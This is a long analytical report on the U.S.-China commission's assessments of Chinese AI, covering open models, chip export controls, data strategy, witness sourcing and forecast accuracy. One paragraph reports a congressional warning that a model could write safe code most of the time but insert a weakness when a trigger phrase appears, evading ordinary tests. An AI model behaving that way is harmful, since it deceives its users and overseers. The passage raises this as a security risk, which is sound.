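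Open publication also helps competitors. Luong credited DeepSeek with popularizing large "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing power by using only part of the model for each piece of text. Leading laboratories in both countries now build models this way. Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, partly because DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had used its open Llama models to advance their own work. If each country can copy what the other publishes, openness may narrow the gap between them without giving China a lead.

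A further objection is that Chinese models get much of their ability from American ones. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on "capabilities extracted from American models". Developers do this through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training their own model to imitate them. Reuters reported the same week that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Because a laboratory that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first, the digital loop better explains how China stays close to the frontier than how it might move ahead. Reliance on distillation does not make Chinese models less attractive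 to customers.

The evidence of American dependence on Chinese models is mixed. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but Luong called this figure rough, and it is too weak to support conclusions about the whole economy. The House committees agreed that the models were already widely used and that much of this use was hard to track.

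Luong acknowledged that Chinese companies had not clearly turned downloads into customers for finished products. She compared the most popular American and Chinese products in each category, using figures from AICPB, a Chinese company that ranks AI products. According to a RAND Corporation study, American language models received 93 percent of visits to language model websites worldwide in August 2025.

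| Type of product | Leading US product, visits in December 2025 | Leading Chinese product, visits in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT, 5.7 billion | DeepSeek, 451 million |
| Search engine | New Bing, 1.3 billion | Nano AI Super Search Agent, 279 million |
| Code assistant | GitHub Copilot, 304 million | Comate, 1.9 million |
| Video generator | Sora, 35 million | Klingai, 14 million |
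| Image generator | SeaArt, 26 million | Jimeng AI, 12 million |
| AI agent | GenSpark, 14 million | Nano AI, 189 million |

Website visits are an imperfect measure, especially for open models. For example, an Airbnb customer who talks to a chatbot built on Qwen does not visit a Chinese website. Nationality is also hard to assign for companies like GenSpark, which has its headquarters in the United States but counts two former Baidu executives among its founders. Still, the differences in visits for chatbots and code assistants are too large to dismiss, and people pay for these products.

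Beijing could also end the digital loop by restricting model exports. On October 16, 2026, it published draft rules to restrict or ban exports of 23 advanced AI technologies, including large language models, according to 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reporting. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so strict rules could stop Chinese companies from releasing the weights of their best models. Developers would keep the copies they already had, but those would soon be out of date.

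### The physical loop

Luong's second loop starts when a factory takes an open model and trains it for one task, such as spotting faulty parts. Cameras record the production line, and engineers use the images to improve the model. The better model can do more, which produces more data. At one factory in Guangdong, AI inspected products using high-definition cameras on a 5G network. The factory cut its equipment repair rate by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

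She thought such data would become more valuable as developers ran out of public text. Epoch AI estimated that leading American companies might use up the high-quality public data for language models between 2026 and 2032. Factory records can't be downloaded from the internet. China has more factories than any other country, as well as widespread 5G networks and subsidies for companies that adopt AI.

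Small models connect the two loops. In a position paper that Luong cited, Nvidia researchers argued that small models could do most of the routine work in systems of AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest models. A company can adapt a small open model in days. Chinese factories therefore get models to adapt from the digital loop and supply the data to improve them.

The Guangdong example supports only the first part of this argument. AI saved the factory a little money, but Luong did not show that the factory's data reached Alibaba or any other developer, or that it improved a later model. Manufacturers have good reason to keep their production data from competitors. Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and that this had become a leading obstacle to better models. Chinese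 law also limits how companies such as Tencent share personal data with other developers.

The robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have published datasets for training robots, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory built a robot control model from a small version of Qwen. These examples come closer to a working loop, but a dataset that anyone can download gives China no exclusive advantage. The companies may keep their best data private, in which case each gains from its own robots but the industry as a whole gains less.

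Earlier witnesses had given the commission other reasons for doubt. In 2019, Helen Toner explained that data about one problem rarely helps with another, so images of faulty circuit boards may do little for a robot that folds clothes. In 2023, the commission largely accepted Jeffrey Ding's argument that China was worse at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it. Luong treated widespread use of AI as China's main strength, but her own figures are closer to Ding's view. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, although its data for China were less complete. These figures cover individual users, however, and China may do better in factories than in offices and homes.

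### Why Luong thought chip controls missed the second loop

US controls on AI chips mainly limit the training of very large models. A factory can download a small model for free, adapt it with far less compute and run it on ordinary hardware beside the production line. Luong concluded that Washington could limit China's training compute and still fail to stop China from gaining an advantage through industrial data, so current policy might be "targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

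This argument overstates how independent the loops are. Someone has to train the open models that factories adapt, and the best small models often learn from much larger ones, as DeepSeek's version of Qwen did. A shortage of advanced chips that slows the development of large models will eventually slow that of small ones too. Chinese factories could use American open models instead, but then they would depend on American companies for their supply.

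Chinese developers still complain about the shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a report for the state newspaper Global Times, describes the launch of MiniMax's M4 model on December 6. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. MiniMax had responded by redesigning the whole system so that only about 0.2 percent of the data entered the calculations. Yan claimed a 55-fold gain in efficiency in two months. The controls appear to have limited the model but also pushed the company to use its chips more efficiently.

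Luong had a stronger argument in saying that chip controls cannot do everything. The Commerce Department designed them to limit military uses of advanced computing, not factory uses such as a camera that inspects washing machines. Whether such a camera is a security problem depends on the commission's broader argument that manufacturing strength would help China in a long war. If that argument is right, better American factories would be a more direct answer than tighter chip controls.

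Several of her suggestions to Congress followed this reasoning. She suggested that the Genesis Mission, the federal program to speed up science with AI, could have a counterpart for manufacturing and logistics, and that schools and vocational programs could train people to use AI at work. She also suggested that Congress consider transparency or reciprocity rules for Chinese models on American platforms, because Chinese developers benefit from data and feedback worldwide while Chinese law restricts the export of data. Reciprocity would be hard to enforce because removing a Chinese model from an American website would not compel Chinese factories to share their records.

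She also wanted American agencies to work on technical standards before Chinese models became the usual starting point for developers. China has been organizing its own group of countries through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatories when it began in July 2026 and 38 by early September, according to 商傳媒. The organization plans to coordinate training, technical standards and governance.

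Luong supported her warning about dependence with a history of Chinese open-source technology, but most of her examples are replacements for foreign products inside China. Red Flag Linux was an alternative to Microsoft Windows, Gitee to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Alibaba's ModelScope to Hugging Face. They show that China has long tried to rely less on foreign technology. Qwen's popularity abroad is more recent and is much better evidence that others might come to depend on China.

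### Data as a national resource

The commission held its fifth hearing of the year on April 30, on China's strategy for acquiring data. The agenda of USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) lists seven witnesses, with Leland Miller and Chris Slevin as co-chairs. Nigel Cory of Crowell Global Advisors, Joseph Lin of the company Twenty and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's CSET discussed what China wanted from data. A second panel covered how it obtained the data and from whom:

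- Gregory Falco, an aerospace engineer at Cornell University
- Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School
- Diane Staheli, a cybersecurity specialist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Edward You, a former FBI agent who had spoken to the commission about biotechnology in 2017

Yves Moreau of the University of Leuven in Belgium submitted a written statement.

While Luong had concentrated on data that Chinese companies produce themselves, Lin (2026) dealt in written testimony with data that China takes from others. He told the commission that Beijing wanted data for AI development and military capabilities as well as for spying. He also said policymakers should stop treating data theft, long-term access to networks and sabotage as separate problems, because an intruder who stays inside a power company's network to copy records could use the same access to shut down equipment in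 a crisis. Lin cited a 2025 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that Beijing might consider aggressive cyber operations against military assets and critical infrastructure if it thought a major conflict with the United States was imminent.

That assessment supports his warning about sabotage better than it supports the connection to AI. Stolen records can help a spy identify a target, but they help train a model only if they are relevant to its task and engineers can clean and organize them. A large theft may therefore seriously harm the United States without helping Chinese AI much.

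On August 18, the commission released an issue brief on how the Chinese state manages data. USCC's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026) traces the policy to Beijing's 2020 decision to make data a "factor of production". The commission had mentioned that decision in 2024, but staff now placed it at the center of a national strategy. They wrote that Beijing wanted data to raise productivity, support its AI goals, and improve intelligence collection and military capabilities, and they described commercial gains as part of a wider contest with the United States.

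Since 2023, China's Finance Ministry has let companies list qualifying data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong wrote that China was the first country with national standards for doing so. A logistics company that spends 1 million yuan organizing its delivery records may be able to record the result as an asset, as it would a truck, instead of deducting the whole cost from that year's profit. This gives companies a reason to collect and organize data, but also to overstate its value. Data listed as an asset may not be useful for training AI models.

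The staff compared the data strategy to Chinese industrial policy. Beijing sets the direction and gives local governments incentives to find uses for data and make money from it. The strategy may therefore have similar weaknesses, such as the duplication that the commission had reported in robotics and the unused capacity in data centers. Luong reported that in three regions that offered cheap electricity for AI, companies were using only 20 to 30 percent of data center capacity.

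### The annual report on chips and computing power

The commission released its 2026 annual report on November 18, four months after some of its members had visited China. By then Randall Schriver had become chair and Mike Kuiken vice chair. AI had become more prominent since the 2017 report, where it took up about two and a half pages. The 2026 contents page lists two chapters under "China's Technology Ambitions". Chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", covers how China turns data into "assets and ammunition". Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control the AI stack "from wafer to weights". The commission labeled it "Part One", which suggests it plans to continue the subject.

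The commission was more positive about chip export controls than Luong had been. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reported that the commission judged China to be behind in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software comparable to Nvidia's CUDA. The commission called the resulting gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still lagged behind Nvidia's and AMD's.

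This is compatible with the commission's statement a year earlier that China could produce world-class models with less computing power. A company can build a competitive model with a limited number of chips and still have too few to serve all its customers or run as many experiments as its rivals. It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. They kept the best lithography machines from Chinese factories, but China was behind in chipmaking before 2022. In 2025, Beijing also told Chinese companies to cancel orders for some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to buy.

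The commission said that China was trying to evade the controls to get the most advanced chips for the PLA's shift to "intelligentized" warfare. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that combined the commission's findings with Reuters reporting, said that organizations connected to the PLA repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for work on cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI. It also said that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, had recently obtained H200s and rented computing power.

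Most of these records show requests to buy chips, not deliveries, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wanted than of what it had. The university's purchase is stronger evidence. The records also bear on the commission's 2024 suggestion that the military might need only a small share of China's advanced chips. If Chinese chips had met that need, military buyers would have had less reason to look for restricted American ones. The buyers may instead have preferred Nvidia's software, but even that would confirm that Huawei had not yet offered a full replacement.

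The commission found that some Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips without importing them, by remotely accessing data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. It had described this method in 2023 and 2024. Two days before the report came out, the Commerce Department announced new limits on such access. The Malaysian cases show a weakness in the commission's 2025 proposal to rent chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them. The proposal works only if the provider checks its customers and obeys American rules.

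Estimates of how many restricted chips China has obtained vary widely. AsiaOne reported that Reuters had found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that used them. A commentary that ChinaTechNews carried on December 1 put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is the value of projects and the other of chips, and neither shows how much went to the military. Also on December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws.

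Control of the whole stack would matter most if Chinese models led customers to buy Chinese chips. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, described this possibility in an analysis summarized by 商傳媒. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing encourages developers to move from CUDA to Huawei's CANN software. If popular open models ran especially well on Ascend, foreign companies might buy the chips too, which could slowly weaken Nvidia's position. Huawei has also written software that lets vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, work with its chips, according to Chi and Xu.

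For now, the lower layers of the stack limit this plan. Huawei's Ascend 950PR still performs worse than Nvidia's processors, and strong demand at home may leave few chips to export. Open weights also make it easier for customers to avoid Chinese hardware, since anyone can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips.

Money is less of a constraint. In its chapter on Hong Kong, the commission described the city as an important source of international capital for mainland technology companies. Radio Free Asia reported that companies under mainland control accounted for 96 percent of new listings there in the first half of 2026. The AI company MiniMax raised money this way in January, and chip controls do not prevent such listings.

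### The AI recommendations of 2026

The commission made its first proposal about Chinese open models. According to Radio Free Asia, the models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization for uses involving critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models came from.

Under such a rule, a power company that wanted to use Qwen to help manage its network would first have to get the model assessed. It would have to apply again when the authorization expired, by which time the model or the known risks might have changed. The rule would not affect a student who used Qwen to write an essay. This approach is sensible because Washington can control which models a power company runs, even though it cannot remove copies of a model from computers around the world.

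There is some evidence that using Chinese models carries risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber threats than comparable American ones, and Luong noted that Chinese models may censor political subjects. The risk to privacy depends on how a company uses the model. A Chinese company can read questions sent to its servers, but a user that runs the model on its own machines and controls their connections can keep its data there.

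The assessments may still miss some problems. In their November study, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. A model could, for example, usually write safe code but insert a weakness when a particular phrase appeared. Buyers may also not know that the rule applies if an American start-up retrains Qwen and sells it under a new name, which is why the disclosure requirement matters. On the day the commission's report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a broader requirement for companies to disclose their use of Chinese models publicly.

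The chairmen of the House committees compared the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment for years because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but a company can usually replace a model more easily than a network of radio towers. Replacing a model would cost more if the company had built many products around it. The House committees also wanted the United States to develop a competitive open-weight alternative. Without one, a company that could not get authorization for Qwen might have to pay much more for a closed American model.

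The commission's main proposal on chips would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies selling advanced AI chips to China would first have to prove that the sale would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed. The test would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process of joining a processor to its memory.

The proposal would add an economic test to the Commerce Department's existing review of whether a chip could help the Chinese military. Nvidia, for example, would have to show that the memory and packaging in a chip for Alibaba could not have gone into one for an American data center. That would be hard to prove when supplies are short, because almost any sale uses something another customer wants. When supplies are plentiful, even a chip useful to the Chinese military could pass easily, so the test could supplement the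 security review but not replace it.

The proposed rule would have little effect unless Nvidia resumes selling licensed Hopper data center chips in China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the day before the report's release that it had stopped shipping them, Stan reported. The rule would have more effect if Washington and Beijing agreed to allow more trade in chips.

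The data proposals would affect ordinary Americans most widely. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, would need a person's consent before selling or sharing it. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. The commission also proposed a "U.S. Data Initiative" to coordinate how federal agencies manage data and to identify data as assets, along with an opt-in system for the use of personal data.

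The ban on transfers addresses the "buy" in the title of Chapter 7. It is a reasonable precaution, because a hostile government could otherwise buy information that would be hard to steal. It would do less to prevent theft, and almost nothing about the industrial data that Luong considered China's main advantage, because that data comes from Chinese factories. The U.S. Data Initiative is closer to her argument. She had written that the United States had no equivalent of China's effort to turn industrial use into a data asset, and the commission's proposal applies part of that idea to the government's own data.

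None of the AI recommendations that Radio Free Asia described would revive the 2024 program to build AGI. In March, Luong had written that many Chinese researchers saw robots and other machines that learn from the physical world as a likely route to AGI, while American investors were betting on ever-larger language models. She noted that China's draft Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". Because the Chinese term does not imply human-level ability, the plan is weak evidence that Beijing has set AGI as a goal. Luong advised policymakers to pay more attention to other technical routes. Doing so would cost far less than a Manhattan Project and would help Congress decide whether it needed one.

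## Who testified and what evidence the commission cited

The commission chooses its witnesses, and its choices changed as AI became more important to its work. The table shows the number of witnesses by employer at the hearings that produced most of its testimony on AI and related technology.

| Hearing | University | Think tank | Company | Consultancy | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, weapons panel that included AI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
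| March 2017, computing, robotics and biotechnology | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| June 2019, AI panel | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2024, witnesses on AI | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025, four witnesses on industry and technology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| April 2026, data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 2025 row is partial because no panel that year dealt with AI. It covers only Kyle Chan and Barry Naughton from universities, Tim Khang of Strider, and Liza Tobin of Garnaut Global. Georgetown's CSET counts as a think tank, although it belongs to a university. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the Defense Department, counts as government.

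In March 2017 the commission heard market analysts, engineers and an FBI agent, none of whom had come to discuss AI. In 2019 and 2024 it heard specialists in Chinese policy documents and military journals. The agenda it posted for April 2026 lists a more varied group, because the subject was data and commissioners wanted experts in cybersecurity, satellites and genetics. Some witnesses returned in new jobs. Edward You testified for the FBI in 2017 and was running his own consulting firm by 2026, and Elsa Kania moved from a consultancy to a think tank between her two appearances.

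None of the witnesses counted here worked for a company that trains leading AI models or designs AI chips. As a result, the commission heard better testimony on what Chinese officials wanted than on what Chinese chips and models could do. Witnesses from such companies would still warrant caution, since Nvidia, for example, would have a stake in any hearing on chip exports.

### The role of Georgetown's CSET

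Witnesses from CSET have testified to the commission about AI since the center's first year: Helen Toner in 2019, Dahlia Peterson in 2023, Ngor Luong in 2024 and Andrew Lohn in 2026. Luong, whom the commission has cited as a witness, then joined its staff and wrote *Two Loops*, which the commission posted.

CSET's work is also prominent in the notes to the 2024 chapter on emerging technologies. The AI part has 253 endnotes. Of the 224 that come before the passage on propaganda, 20 cite CSET, and 11 of those cite a single study of Chinese military contracts from 2020. Only three of the 224 cite testimony from the February 2024 hearing.

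CSET is a sensible source of evidence because its researchers translate Chinese documents and publish their methods. Their findings have often been reassuring, as when Toner argued that China had no general advantage in data. But repeated citations of one study can look like separate confirmations. Eleven notes cite the contract study, which is a single piece of evidence based on eight months of unclassified purchases. Any mistake in sorting the contracts would affect every statement that relies on the study.

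### What the 2024 chapter cites

The sources that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used in 2024 varied greatly by subject. The next table counts every source, including repeats, in the notes to three passages: the opening discussion of advanced chips (19 notes), the discussion of AI models (20 notes) and most of the discussion of military AI (22 notes).

| Kind of source | Chips | Models | Military AI |
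|---|---|---|---|
| News and magazines | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Think tanks | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Chinese-language documents | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| US government documents | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Consultancies and business research | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Company web pages | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Testimony to the commission | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 36 | 51 |

For military AI, the commission's staff read what Chinese officers and engineers had written. Eight of the 23 Chinese-language citations are to technical journal articles, on subjects such as route planning for groups of unmanned helicopters. Most of the rest are to military newspapers and websites. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA hopes to do and what worries its writers, but weaker evidence of what its equipment can do. For that, the commission relied largely on CSET's contract study.

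In its passage on AI models, the commission relied mainly on journalists. Three-quarters of the citations are to news outlets and magazines, and a quarter are to *The New York Times* alone. Four notes cite the same *Times* article from February 2024, but they give two different dates for it. The commission cited no research papers or Chinese-language documents, although developers in both countries were publishing technical reports on their models. Journalists can learn things from interviewing engineers that no paper contains, but judging how far one model trails another also requires test results, which the commission had only at second hand.

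The evidence on computing power is even narrower. In the paragraph that explains the American lead, the commission cited one article in six consecutive notes. Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who wrote the article, both worked for firms that advise businesses on China. They are respected specialists and may well have been right, but the commission cited no other source in that paragraph for its judgment that the United States led. It repeated the judgment in its key findings.

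The table lists few company claims because most reached the commission through the press. For example, the commission cited CNBC and *The Wall Street Journal* for Baidu's claim that its Ernie 3.5 model had beaten GPT-4. The count of sources therefore understates how much of the evidence began with a company describing its own product.

### How a Huawei claim reached the commission

The commission's statement that Huawei's Ascend 910B could reach 80 percent of the Nvidia A100's performance began with a talk by Wang Tao in Nanjing in June 2024. TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive* (2024) identified Wang as chief operating officer of the Jiangsu Kunpeng & Ascend Ecological Innovation Center, which promotes the use of Huawei's processors. The center dates from a 2019 agreement between Huawei and a Nanjing development zone.

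According to TMTPost, Wang said that companies such as iFlytek were using large clusters of Ascend chips at 0.8 to 1.2 times the efficiency of the A100. He also said that nearly half of China's large models had chosen Ascend, a claim that the commission reported separately. The efficiency range is for whole clusters, whose speed depends on networks and software as well as chips. TMTPost did not report how efficiency was measured.

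The *South China Morning Post* also covered Wang's remarks, and other outlets repeated its report. Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia* turned the range into two results, 80 percent of the A100's performance in training language models and 20 percent better than the A100 in some other tests. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Self-developed AI Chip Challenges NVIDIA* (2024) gave the first figure as "up to 80%" and called Wang an executive director of Huawei, a much more senior title. TrendForce may have confused him with another man of the same name.

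The commission cited TechRadar's *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100*, which repeated the *South China Morning Post* figures. Wang was a manager at a regional promotion center in Jiangsu, but TechRadar left out the center and called Wang the chief operating officer of "Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng ecosystem", which implied a company-wide role. The commission used almost the same title.

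The commission also wrote "up to 80 percent", although TechRadar had not. TMTPost reported 0.8 as the bottom of a range, so "up to" turned the lowest figure into the highest and made Huawei's claim more modest than the one Wang had apparently made.

The claim is more revealing when set beside the chips' specifications. In theory, an A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the fastest 910B can perform 400 trillion, according to CSET. If the 910B really did 80 percent as much work in training, it was using its hardware much less effectively than the A100:

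0.8 × 312 ÷ 400 = 0.62

For each unit of theoretical speed, the 910B delivered about 62 percent of what the A100 did. That would fit the complaints about Huawei's software. It would also fit the view of analysts in a Reuters report cited by the commission, who thought the 910B was comparable in raw computing power but behind in performance. However, Huawei had at least four versions of the chip, and the slowest had a theoretical speed of 280 trillion operations per second. For that version, the figure would be 89 percent. The reports do not identify which version Wang had in mind.

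The commission followed the claim with a quotation from CSET that "the performance increase is smaller than advertised". A reader would naturally take this as a reply to Wang, but it is about something else. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET had compared the 910B with Huawei's own earlier chip, the Ascend 910. Huawei's figures showed a gain of 80 trillion operations a second, from 320 trillion to 400 trillion. CSET divided the gain into three parts:

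- 40 trillion from a faster clock, which lets the chip complete more cycles each second
- 20 trillion from an extra processing unit in each core
- 20 trillion from a change in what Huawei counted

Huawei had counted only the operations of the matrix units for the Ascend 910, but for the 910B it also counted those of the vector units, which do simpler calculations. By the new method the 910 would have scored 340 trillion, so the real gain was 60 trillion. CSET's analysis is careful, but it does not show that the 910B falls short of the A100. In the same analysis, CSET called the 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100, which the commission did not quote.

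TechRadar had already put the same CSET findings beside Wang's claim. The commission cited CSET directly, so its staff had probably seen the original, but they arranged the evidence much as TechRadar had. Nobody at any stage had published an independent test, and CSET worked from technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers that used them.

Four weeks before the commission released its report, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI product and found a 910B made by TSMC. CSET had believed that SMIC made the 910B in China. It attributed the chip's smaller number of active cores to SMIC's low yields or limited capacity, and the commission repeated that explanation. If TSMC made many of the chips, the 910B was still evidence of Huawei's skill in design, but much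 weaker evidence that China could manufacture such chips itself.

Four months after Wang had praised the 910B in public, Huawei told reporters that it "has never launched the 910B chip", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024). The commission had probably finished its text by then, since its latest sources date from early October.

The commission attributed the 80 percent figure to Huawei, called it a claim and gave two reasons to doubt it. Its conclusion that Chinese AI chips trailed American ones did not depend on Wang. But its source for the figure was a third-hand news story, and one of its reasons for doubt concerned a different question.

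### The charge that the commission is hawkish by design

Critics of the commission can point to the law that created it. Congress asked it to study the security implications of economic ties with China, so the staff look for dangers and have less reason to measure benefits. A study of Chinese investment in American AI companies, for instance, will devote more space to the technology that might leak than to the start-ups that might fail without the money.

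The members' careers may reinforce this. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair, worked in Congress for two decades, including for the Senate Armed Services Committee and as senior national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who appointed him to the commission. *The China Commission's Report* identifies Leland Miller, another member, appointed by the Republican speaker Mike Johnson, as the head of China Beige Book, a company that sells data on the Chinese economy.

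Business ties are a weaker part of the case than they may seem, because neither Jacob Helberg's ties nor Miller's show that money decided a commissioner's vote. Helberg, who led the public argument for an AGI program, advised a company that could profit from one. Miller's interest is harder to interpret because his company may gain when Beijing hides its statistics, but its customers include investors who want to do business in China.

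The recommendations are better evidence. The 2024 technology chapter has six. Four of them would mainly restrict Chinese companies and investors:

- require approval for Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States
- restrict or ban imports of advanced humanoid robots and some energy equipment
- extend planned rules on internet-connected cars to other connected devices, including appliances and industrial machinery
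- bar China-based investors from seats on the boards of companies in strategic technologies

The other two would support American work on AGI and quantum technology. None would ease a restriction or extend cooperation with China. The proposal on robots stands out because it asked Congress to restrict a trade that hardly existed. The commission itself reported that Chinese humanoid robot companies were apparently not yet making commercial sales. Still, banning a product is less disruptive before anyone depends on it.

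The commission treated AI safety talks similarly. It reported that China had attended Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, supported an American-led United Nations resolution on AI in March 2024 and met American officials in Geneva that May. It called this "surface-level engagement", with some justification, since China had declined to join a declaration on the military use of AI. But Jacob Stokes, its own witness on military AI, had told it that such talks were worth having, and it did not recommend continuing them.

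### Beijing's view and the July 2026 visit

Commentators in China regard the commission as an opponent. The news site Guancha called it hawkish and accused it of hype in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The story drew on Reuters and covered the commission's August brief on Chinese data policy. Guancha is strongly nationalist, so its wording is better evidence of the commission's reputation in China than of the commission's methods.

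The brief came out about three weeks after Kuiken led a delegation to China, the commission's first visit in seven years. Kuiken complained that the delegation could not arrange many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst who has long studied Chinese technology, said the meetings were refused because Chinese officials see the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commission had recommended closer scrutiny of China's AI industry, supply chains and scientific cooperation, so an executive who spoke frankly to its members would take a risk for little benefit.

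Simon's explanation is persuasive. A Chinese chip designer who admitted to a shortage of memory chips might find the admission used in a report to support tighter controls on memory. But refusing meetings also has a drawback for Beijing, because the commission then has to rely more on documents, satellite images, customs records and American newspapers, and the people who produce these may be no friendlier to China. The meetings that did take place are also uncertain evidence, because Chinese hosts could choose which companies the visitors saw.

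Critics can also object to the timing. In August, three months before the annual report came out, Kuiken was already calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. He had evidence to go on, since the commission had held its data hearing in April and had completed its visit by then. But when a vice chair announces a conclusion in advance, it is harder for colleagues to reach a different one.

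### The commission's defense

A Republican and a Democrat preside together over each commission hearing, and all twelve members approved the 2025 report. This is good evidence that neither party controls the commission, but it doesn't show that the commission isn't hawkish. Congressional leaders choose the members, and leaders of both parties have favored a hard line on China for years, so the vote could have been unanimous because the members already agreed about China.

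A stronger defense of the commission is that it posts its witnesses' written testimony and a transcript of the questions. Anyone can therefore find that it left Kania's list of PLA weaknesses out of its 2019 finding on AI, or that Stokes doubted the autonomy of Chinese weapons. Publishing these documents suggests that the commission did not want only to alarm Congress.

The commission has also invited witnesses who disagree with it. Jeffrey Ding testified in 2019 that China was not about to overtake the United States. In 2023 the commission largely accepted his argument that China was poor at spreading new technology, and it cited the argument again in 2024. The 2024 chapter also includes a warning against judging China by its large number of AI papers, because of plagiarism, fraud and the highest retraction rate in the world.

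These examples suggest that the charge of hawkishness fits the commission's key findings and recommendations better than its hearings and full chapters. The hearings and chapters contain plenty of doubt about Chinese AI, but the key findings leave much of it out, and the recommendations lean heavily toward restriction. A member of Congress who reads only the first pages of a chapter therefore gets a more alarming account than one who reads the whole chapter.

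A commissioner who supports a report but objects to part of it may attach additional views. William Reinsch, who led a trade association for American exporters, dissented from the first annual report in 2002 and later added separate views to several others. Congress learns more from such statements than from a unanimous vote, because they show which proposals the members argued about and why.

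## How the commission's judgements compare with later measurements

Few of the commission's statements about Chinese AI are precise enough to check. The table lists eight that are, including four descriptions of the situation at the time and four forecasts. A sensible forecast can fail because of events that nobody foresaw, so the table gives the strength of the original evidence as well as the outcome.

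| Year | Statement | Kind | Evidence at the time | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China is "on par" with the US in AI | Description | Weak; most of the commission's own figures favored the US | Wrong |
| 2017 | China will have an exascale computer by 2020, the US by 2021 | Forecast | Fair; official schedules | Both about a year late, China reportedly first |
| 2023 | Chip smuggling is probably not viable in the long term | Forecast | Weak; high prices rewarded smugglers | Wrong so far |
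| 2024 | Chinese models trail by at least one year, or at least two | Description | Fair; informed opinions, few test results | One year was about right in early 2024; two was too long |
| 2024 | The US leads in total compute | Description | Fair; no American figure | Correct |
| 2024 | China is unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips with current technology | Forecast | Good | Correct so far |
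| 2024 | More top AI researchers work in the US, but China is gaining | Description | Good, but two years old | Correct for 2022; uncertain now |
| 2025 | Chinese AI companies will stay competitive | Forecast | Thin; less than a year of model releases | Correct so far |

### How testers turn scores into months

To convert a gap in test scores into months, testers have to work out when an American model first reached the level of the latest Chinese one.

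The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treated AI models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and together they determine the chance of a correct answer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the actual results. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

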